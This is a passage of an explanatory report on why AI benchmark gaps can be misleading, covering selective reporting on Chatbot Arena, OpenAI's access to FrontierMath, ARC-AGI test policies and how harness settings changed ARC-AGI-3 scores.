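Filtering out questions can widen the gap between models even when the filter treats them equally. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a harder version of CritPt v2, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 questions that each of seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models would also solve the 30 removed questions, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and 78%, so the filter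 would have widened GPT-6 Astra's lead from about 6 points to 11.

This filter removes only questions that all seven models solved every time, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others. It can help a model outside the group, because its failures on the 30 removed questions no longer count.

### The best of many results

Developers can also select results after a fair test. A company might train ten variants of a model, test them all and announce the highest score. If the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be 7.7 points too high on average, because it is the one that chance raised the most.

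| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 |

These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve and are independent from variant to variant. If all the variants are tested on the same items, their errors are correlated, and picking the best one inflates the score less. The inflation also shrinks as the test gets longer, because it is proportional to the standard error. Retesting the winner on new items removes it, provided the developer publishes the second score whatever it is.

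Selecting among benchmarks can distort a result more. Suppose a developer compares its own model with an equally good one on 20 separate tests of 25 items, and each model solves about half of the items on any test. The gap on each test has a standard error of about 14 points. On the test most favorable to the developer's model, that model will lead by about 26 points on average. The developer could report this extreme gap even after marking every answer correctly.

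### Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many variants there in private and publish only the best result. They drew on about two million votes, examined 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

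Arena, as the leaderboard's operator is now called, disputed how much a developer gains this way. A simulation in the study showed a gain of 100 Elo points from testing 20 variants. Arena objected in its reply that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports a separate simulation of 50 identical variants, which produced negligible differences in score. Arena put the effect at about a tenth of the size claimed.

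A rough calculation supports the operators' view of the role of luck. For a model that wins about half of its comparisons against opponents with known ratings, the standard error of its Elo rating is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6 points, and the best of 20 identical variants would gain about 12 points by luck. Luck alone would produce a gain of 100 points if each variant had only about 40 votes.

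But a developer's variants are rarely identical, and picking the best one can produce a model that voters actually prefer. The Decoder reports that the operators defended this use of private tests as a legitimate way to find out which variant people prefer. The ranking describes that variant accurately, but it misleads the public if the developer releases a different one.

Something like this happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which rose to second place in early April 2025. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse to them than some models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may be that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one available to users. If so, the difference between the tested and released models probably mattered more than luck among the 27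 variants.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, to three, for example. Publishing every result would let readers correct for selection, whichever side is right about the size of its effect. Even the disputed 100 points would give a model only 64% of the votes against an equally good rival, so this kind of selection can change the order of closely ranked models but can't produce a lead as large as the invented 580 points for "Claude Saga 6".

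### Why striking results from small tests shrink

Selection can exaggerate a gap even when no tester does anything wrong. When people pay attention only to statistically significant results, small studies must greatly overestimate an effect to be noticed. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this overestimate a Type M (for magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

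For example, suppose model A's true score is 55% and model B's is 45%, and each model answers its own random sample of 25 questions. The standard error of the gap is about 14 points, so only a gap of 28 points or more is statistically significant. About 11% of such tests produce a gap that large, and those gaps average 34 points, more than three times the true gap. B is ahead in about one in 30 of these significant results, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S (sign) error.

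| Items per model | Share of tests with a significant gap | Average size of the significant gaps (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 34 points |
| 300 | 69% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 points |

If a hundred people each ran the 25-item test and posted only significant results, readers would see about eleven posts, nearly all reporting that A was far ahead, even if every poster measured honestly. A reader who sees one of these posts needs to know how many similar tests had no significant result, which the poster may not know either.

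Lucky results of this kind would still almost never turn a 10-point difference into a 72-point gap. Choosing the questions after seeing the answers can easily do so, so for a gap that large, where the 25 questions came from matters more than how many tests went unreported.

### A new set of tests for Kimi K3.1 Pro

The choice of tests also explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro lost fourth place in the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, which combined ten tests. It scored 46 on version 5 and, as Pearl reports, dropped to ninth.

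Ranks also change when new models arrive, so Kimi's distance from the leader is a better measure of its fall. That distance grew from 3 points to 12 after Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two, revised three others and changed the weights. Scores on four of the new or revised tests account for nearly all of Kimi's distance from Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when version 5 came out. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

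| Test in version 5 | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |

The last column shows the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight. The two new tests contribute almost 7 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, Kimi still scored highest of all the models, at 67%. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests in version 5, so a publisher who reported only one test could make any of the six rank first.

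Why Kimi did worse on the new tests is less clear. In version 5, tests with private questions or withheld answers rose to 60% of the index, and Pearl suggests that the firm wanted to curb the practice of preparing models with old questions. Another explanation, from the physicist Stephen Hsu, is that Chinese developers have not made maths and science a priority.

The scores give Hsu's explanation some support. A science test contributes the most to the gap. On FrontierCode, whose tasks are private, Kimi scored 25.5%, almost the same as the 25.7% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks above it overall. This comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for Kimi on the older public questions.

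## Who has seen the questions

A model may do well on old public questions because it has already seen them. Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or answers, in training or during the test. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený point out in *M-GATE* (2026) that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

If every model has met the same items, all the scores rise and the ranking may survive. A gap appears when only one model has met them. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items and solves the rest at its true rate p. Its expected score is:

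m + (1 − m)p

In the invented example, model A scored 84% on 25 items and model B scored 12%. If A were no better than B, it would need to have memorised about 20 of the 25 answers to get its score. A language model can easily store 20 short answers, so the size of a gap is no evidence against contamination.

### Degrees of access

A test can be unpublished and still be familiar to one of the companies that take it.

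| Degree of access | What the developer has | What it could do with the items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions and usually answers | Train on them, on purpose or by accident, and run the test at will | The public ARC-AGI puzzles |
| Shared with one developer | Unpublished questions and answers that its rivals lack | The same, without its rivals being able to | Most of FrontierMath in early 2025 |
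| Questions without answers | Questions only | Study the topics and style, and try to work out the answers | The planned FrontierMath holdout |
| Semi-private | Questions that pass through its servers during a test | Nothing if it deletes them, otherwise the same as with questions alone | The ARC-AGI semi-private sets |
| Fully withheld | Nothing | Prepare for the kind of item it expects | The private set for the ARC Prize competition |

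An evaluator can keep test questions fully hidden from a model's developer only by running the model on machines the developer doesn't control. The strongest commercial models run on servers owned by their developers or by hosting companies, so nearly every outside test of them is semi-private at best.

Keeping only the answers secret protects a benchmark less as time passes, because a developer with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or wait for a stronger model to do it.

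### How access can help without training on the answers

A developer with a copy of a test can run it during development and keep whichever training method or saved version of the model scores highest. The test then influences the finished model even if none of its questions enter the training data. If an outsider tests only the finished model, the developer gets a single score, too late to use in those choices.

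Part of the gain is luck and disappears on new questions, as it does when a company reports the best of many variants. But part of it can be real, though narrow. Suppose a benchmark is 60% number theory and 40% geometry. One version of a model solves 40% of the number theory and 10% of the geometry, and another version does the reverse. Both would score 25% on an even mix of the two subjects, but on this benchmark the first scores 28% and the second 22%. A developer with access to the questions would know to announce the first. Extra questions written by the same people would not expose this tuning, because they would have the same mix of subjects.

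Access also lets a developer find the prompts, tools and time limits that suit a test. Even knowing only the format may help, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks without seeing the benchmark's own. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored about four times as high as the previous best model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games whose format became public before Anthropic developed the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that annotators could have labelled useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, and that training could have rewarded the model for exploring and working out the rules.

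Anthropic has not explained the jump. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Either preparation for one format or a difference in the skills the two tests measure would produce this pattern, and outsiders can't inspect Witness to find out which it is.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute about access concerns FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to e-mail problems, and many readers assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

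On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, most rival models scored around 2%, so o3 appeared to be about twelve times better. An updated version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, included a line thanking OpenAI for its support.

After criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions except for a planned holdout of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

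The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's role. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them never learned this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for openness.

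OpenAI was to receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 holdout problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a separate set that Epoch AI had kept private. But Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 problems when it published its clarification, so they could not have been used to check the December score.

A finished holdout of that size would reveal a large leak but probably not a small one. Suppose a model's true score is 10%, but leaked answers raise it to 25% on the 250 problems that its developer has seen. The scores on the two parts would then differ by 15 points, with a standard error of about 5 points if Epoch AI chose the 50 holdout problems at random. Comparing the scores would usually reveal a leak of that size, but not one that added only 5 points.

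The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. This promise was the main safeguard until the holdout was ready. Several critics wanted it in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly verify it and companies often train on data without noticing. It would at least have exposed OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it.

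OpenAI's staff had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test, and the company's side denied having used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. That denial goes further than the promise, because it also covers using the data to choose between versions of a model. It is more plausible because work on the problems seems to have begun only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before December.

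Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that in his personal opinion the score was legitimate and OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. He added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had done its own evaluation. The incentive argument is only moderately convincing. OpenAI planned to release o3, so others would eventually test it, but the company got its publicity in December, four months before the test.

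### Why 25% became 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI reported that the model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the difference from OpenAI's score may be due to OpenAI using a stronger harness or more computation, or to differences in the problems. OpenAI's score came from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

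Chance is not a good explanation for the difference, because the Wilson intervals don't overlap. A score of 25% on 180 problems has an interval of 19% to 32%, and a score of 10% on 290 problems has an interval of 7% to 14%.

The change of problems can't explain the whole difference either, if the later version still contained the original 180. At 10%, the released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 private problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, its score on those would have been 16%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions ten more problems that Epoch had made public by then. If those ten also came from the original set and o3 solved them all, its score would rise to 22%, still below the earlier score.

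The evidence for a change in the model is much better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. According to BusinessGhana, the foundation added that every released version of o3 used less computation than the one it had tested. In *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025), Gülen reports OpenAI's own explanation, which was that it had tuned the released model for speed.

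OpenAI's December results also suggest that the amount of computation affected the score. They included a lower-bound score that matched the one Epoch AI later found. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the time that o3 scored above 25% with aggressive test-time compute settings. So the same model apparently scored from about 10% to 25% on the same problems, depending on how long it could work. OpenAI later reduced the computation and also changed the model, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in score.

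The part played by the harness remains open, since OpenAI did not publish the one it had used.

Contamination is harder to dismiss than the change of problems, but the results can be explained without it. By the formula above, a model with a true score of 10% would reach 25% on 180 problems if it had memorised 30 answers. OpenAI had far more answers than that, but a model that had memorised most of them would have scored well above 25%. Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the gap between 10% and 25%. Recalling an answer takes little computation, so memorised answers should have raised the lower December score too.

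None of these figures rule out subtler uses of the problems, such as choosing between versions of o3. Epoch AI's test could not detect such uses, because OpenAI also had most of the 290 problems. The only evidence against them is OpenAI's denial and the short time available.

The gap narrowed but remained large. An experimental version of o3 that used a great deal of computation scored about twelve times as high as the models OpenAI compared it with, which had reached 2% in December. The released version scored about five times as high as that 2%, so a customer who expected the experimental version's score would have been disappointed.

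### o3-mini and the benchmark since then

A similar dispute arose over o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI published its figure with the release, so the gap is less likely to come from a difference between an experimental model and the public one.

The choice of problems could explain the difference only in an extreme case. In Epoch AI's test, o3-mini scored 11% on about 290 problems, which is about 32 correct answers. For those answers to produce a score of 32%, OpenAI's version would have had to contain no more than about 100 problems, including every one that o3-mini solved in Epoch AI's test.

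That leaves the harness, computation and contamination. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and that Epoch AI lacked "full insight into their methods". The post also points out that the two sets of results differed across FrontierMath's tiers of difficulty. In Epoch AI's test, o3-mini did better on the easiest tier than on the two harder ones, as one would expect, but OpenAI reported very similar scores for the third tier and for the benchmark as a whole.

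Memorised answers could flatten the scores in this way, because the answer to a hard problem is as easy to recall as the answer to an easy one. A harness with good computing tools might do the same if many of the hard problems can be solved by heavy calculation. The writer of the post had also watched models go in circles on contest problems for 14- and 15-year-olds, and doubted that better prompting or tools would have helped them much, but this is one person's impression of other problems. The o3-mini discrepancy is less well explained than the one for o3, and the published figures don't show whether it came from a better set-up or prior exposure.

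According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the full benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Other developers can see only the public problems and any that pass through their servers during a test.

Despite this access, OpenAI has not stayed in first place. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%. The tier has 41 private problems, so the lead is about five problems, which is too few to prove that Fable 5 is better at problems of this kind. The result is still hard to reconcile with the access giving OpenAI a large advantage, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

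### What secrecy costs the reader

Keeping a test private reduces the number of people who can find its faults. FrontierMath's problems were almost all secret, and Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of them in June 2026.

M-GATE, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, involves the same compromise. Burkert and colleagues keep the test sentences private, which they acknowledge makes their results harder to reproduce, but they publish a leaderboard and a few examples that are not part of the live test. The best model scores 0.36 on the grammar task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers who suspect that some of the test sentences are ambiguous, or that linguists would disagree about them, cannot check them.

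The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, tries to keep its tests both secret and checkable. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that people can solve without special training. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into two tiers, public and private, and splits the private tier into a semi-private set and a fully private one:

- Public tasks are open to everyone, for research and practice.
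- Semi-private tasks serve to test commercial models, and the foundation sends them to the companies' servers.
- Fully private tasks are for the foundation's own competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to them.

The foundation reports record scores only on the semi-private and fully private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Readers can't try the hidden tasks, but results from human testers partly make up for this by showing that the tasks can be solved. Two people tried the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

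AI companies donate to the foundation, just as OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the policy gives donors no access to the withheld tasks. Every company whose models the foundation tests must also agree to zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no copy of the questions or the model's replies. The foundation disables web search during tests because a search query could leak a task. It acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

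The foundation also watches the difference between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model that has memorized them should do worse on the semi-private ones. If that difference shrinks over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but it also shrinks when models become good at all the tasks. ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* lists at least ten entries with the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model at that level can't do more than 1.5 points better on the public tasks, so the comparison is no longer a useful way to detect a leak.

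Outside teams can submit their own open-source systems for verification. The foundation accepts a new score only if the results on the two sets are close enough:

| Benchmark | Which set is easier | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, or hardly | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

This rule lets outsiders use a public test to learn something about a hidden one. Anyone can run an open-source system on the public tasks, and its verified score on the hidden tasks can't be far from the score they get.

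The limits are rough, however. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that scored 15% on the public tasks and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass. The limit for ARC-AGI-2 may be too strict. Each of its two sets has 120 tasks, and if the foundation had drawn the tasks at random, a system that had seen neither set and could solve about half of the tasks would exceed the limit by chance more than 60% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty lowers that figure, but probably not to a negligible level.

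Commercial models do not have to meet these limits, but their scores can be compared in the same way. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public tasks and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The 5.6-point difference is well within the 15-point limit. However, the higher score on the public tasks is unexpected, because the foundation considers them harder. Practice on the public games or chance could explain it.

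### The delayed test of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the rule against keeping data prevented a test of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model then available. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. The foundation promised to post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private questions from Fable 5.

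The foundation would have had no way to check what happened to the tasks during the 30 days that Anthropic kept the data. Keeping data does not mean training on it, and nobody has accused Anthropic of planning to do so, but a leak would have weakened every later comparison, including those between other companies' models. The refusal also meant that, for a while, there was no verified score for Fable 5 on puzzles that Anthropic had not seen.

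The foundation eventually tested Fable 5. Its results page now lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated 9 June, the model's release date, and doesn't include the date or terms of the test. Since the foundation still requires zero retention from every company, Anthropic presumably made an exception for the foundation.

This was less of a problem with later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the features of Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks. As with every semi-private test, trusting these scores requires trusting that the company deleted the questions as it agreed to, which no reader can verify.

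## Whether the models were compared under the same conditions

Two models can answer the same secret questions under different conditions. In the invented example, model A may have had an hour per item and notes from its earlier steps, while model B had ten minutes and no notes. A reader can credit the 72-point gap to the models only if everything else that affects the score was the same for both, or differed too little to matter.

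| Condition | What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions and the version of the benchmark | OpenAI ran o3 on 180 FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI used 290 |
| Harness | Prompts, memory and the handling of long conversations | One model keeps its earlier reasoning and the other loses it |
| Tools | Code execution, web search, files | Only one model can write a program to search for the answer |
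| Attempts | Tries per item and how they count | One score allows a single try, the other any success in five |
| Computation | Time, tokens, money and reasoning effort | OpenAI's December test of o3 used more than the released model did |
| Model version | The model that the claim names | Meta entered a chat-tuned Llama 4 Maverick that users could not get |
| Scoring rule | The grader and the formula | One score counts finished games, the other also penalises wasted moves |

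Identical limits can still affect models differently. For example, a cap of 32,000 tokens per answer would hold back gpt-oss-120B on GPQA-Diamond but not a model that reasons more briefly.

### How a weak baseline enlarges a gap

A developer knows its own model well and has much more reason to find the best settings for it than for a rival's. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes how this can lead a developer to test its new model with the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting, but compare it with competitors' scores that are older, were obtained at lower effort or come from a third party.

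If poor settings lower the weaker model's score, they distort the ratio between the two scores more than the difference in points, because the ratio divides by the weaker score. For example, if model A answered 21 of 25 questions correctly and better settings raised model B from 3 correct answers to 9, A's lead would shrink by a third, from 72 percentage points to 48, while the ratio would fall by two thirds, from 7 to 2.3.

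Settings matter most on long tasks. If a task takes 40 steps and one serious mistake ruins it, a model that makes such a mistake on 1% of steps will finish 67% of its tasks (0.99^40). If a poor harness raises the mistake rate to 3%, the same model will finish 30% (0.97^40), a gap of 37 points caused by the harness alone.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 included several extreme gaps, and enough detail was published to separate the models' effect on them from the harness's. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small puzzle games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model receives each frame as text and replies with an action, such as a key press or a click on a cell.

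The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level that it completes, the model earns:

(h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, a typical number of actions for people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and a model that uses five times the baseline on a level has to stop.

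This formula magnifies differences between models. A model that matches the baseline number of actions on every level scores 100%, and one that finishes every level in twice that number scores 25%. A model that completes only the first level of every five-level game, in four times the baseline number of actions, scores 1/15 × 1/16, or 0.42%. A model can therefore make some progress in every game and still score below 1%.

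### From 0.43% to 30.2%

No frontier model reached 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a test later that spring in which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation tested both models on the semi-private games in its standard harness. GPT-5.5's score was more than twice as high, but the difference was a quarter of a percentage point, equivalent to 14% of the marks for a single game. The foundation also runs each test only once, so the ratio between the scores is very weak evidence of a gap in ability.

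The foundation soon found that its prompt had put some models at a disadvantage. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread of 1 June, GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while others wrote out their reasoning. Only the text of a reply carried over to the next turn, so the GPT and Gemini models often had no record of their earlier reasoning. The foundation rewrote the prompt to explain what carried over. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The six were almost certainly the four models tested at launch plus GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

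GPT-5.5's 0.43% is therefore a weak baseline. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July, 18 times as high, but its prompt included an instruction to keep notes.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, almost four times Sol's score. Both results came from the semi-private games and the official harness, but the conditions may still have differed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the question of whether the foundation connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

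### The two settings that OpenAI changed

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. They looked through Sol's attempts and concluded that the harness was causing much of the confusion. As they explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a turn in the official harness worked like this:

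1. The harness sent the model the current frame and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasoned in private, then replied with an action and sometimes a brief note.
3. The game carried out the action and returned the next frame.
4. The harness added the reply and the new frame to the record, and threw away the private reasoning.
5. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

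The first setting, retained reasoning, changes the fourth step. Suppose the model works out in its private reasoning that two blocks move as mirror images, and uses this to plan its next ten moves. In the official harness, the next turn's input includes the key it pressed but not the reason, unless the model wrote the plan into its reply. With retained reasoning, the plan stays in the conversation. Developers can retain reasoning in OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, by passing the previous response's identifier.

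The second setting, compaction, changes the fifth step. A frame has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 frames. A person may need 50 actions for one of the longer levels, so a model could lose its first observations before finishing. Compaction replaces the older conversation with a summary, which can keep the rules the model discovered while dropping the frames that led to them.

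With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move.

This result also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. In a game with mirrored movement, the model identified the mirror effect, then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on a plan. ARC Prize attributed this to a weakness in how the model formed theories, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move would behave similarly. The diagnosis could still be partly right, since nobody has published a run of GPT-5.5 with the two settings on.

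OpenAI's result of 38.3% for Sol doesn't establish that Sol has overtaken Opus 5, as some readers concluded, because Opus 5's 30.2% came from a different set of games and a different harness. In the official harness, Sol and Opus 4.8 both scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, with Opus 4.8 scoring 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. The foundation's launch paper and June thread describe the public games as easier, but its later testing policy describes them as harder.

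### Two official scores for each model

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, and the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses each AI company's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, those features are retained reasoning and compaction.

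Astra's best scores in the standard harness and in the adapter came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At high, two levels lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The adapter therefore raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

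*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. It also gives standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The article is from a minor news site, but its two adapter scores match the ARC Prize Foundation's, which makes the standard scores more credible.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
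|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (old prompt) | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (old prompt) | Semi-private | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | missing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
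| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation began reporting scores with provider settings in September, so the older models have no such scores. It doesn't label Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but if Faisal's 81.2% is the standard score, the 97.7% must come from the adapter.

### What is left of 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. News reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which makes Astra look almost 13 times as good as a model OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that The Next Web, which published the article, had printed the same comparison at launch. The mistake is easy to make because the foundation's main results table lists 7.78%, 30.16% and 99.95%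 in a single column with no labels, even though the foundation promises to label each harness clearly.

Both scores come from the semi-private games, so the items match. To find out how much of the gap comes from the models, a reader needs scores for both models in the same harness. Those scores exist for the standard harness. Sol has no semi-private score with the adapter, so a reader can only estimate one from the public games. On those games, the two settings multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9, a gain of 25 points. Applying the same ratio to Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games gives about 22%, while adding 25 points gives about 33%. Both estimates assume that the foundation's adapter would have helped Sol as much as OpenAI's own set-up did.

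| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed harnesses, as widely repeated | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points | 12.8 |
| Both in the standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points | 8.1 |
| Both with the provider's settings | 22–33% (estimate) | 99.9% | 67–78 points | 3.0–4.5 |

Astra is far ahead of Sol in every row, so the extreme gap is real. Chance can't explain it, because with 55 games the standard error is at most 6.7 points for a score and at most about 10 for the gap. But the thirteenfold lead appears only when the models swap harnesses.

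The harness's share of the 92-point gap depends on whether the model or the harness changes first. Switching from Sol to Astra in the standard harness accounts for 55 points, and then changing the harness accounts for the other 37. If the harness changes first, it accounts for only about 15 to 25 points, because Sol gains fewer points from it than Astra does, and the model accounts for the rest.

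### Whether the standard harness stayed the same

The 55-point gap also depends on the standard harness being the same in September as in July, and the foundation's descriptions of it changed in between. The July version of ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* has no harness labels. The September version, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, describes the standard harness as carrying a model's chosen notes forward throughout a game. According to OpenAI's July account, older notes disappeared once the record grew too long.

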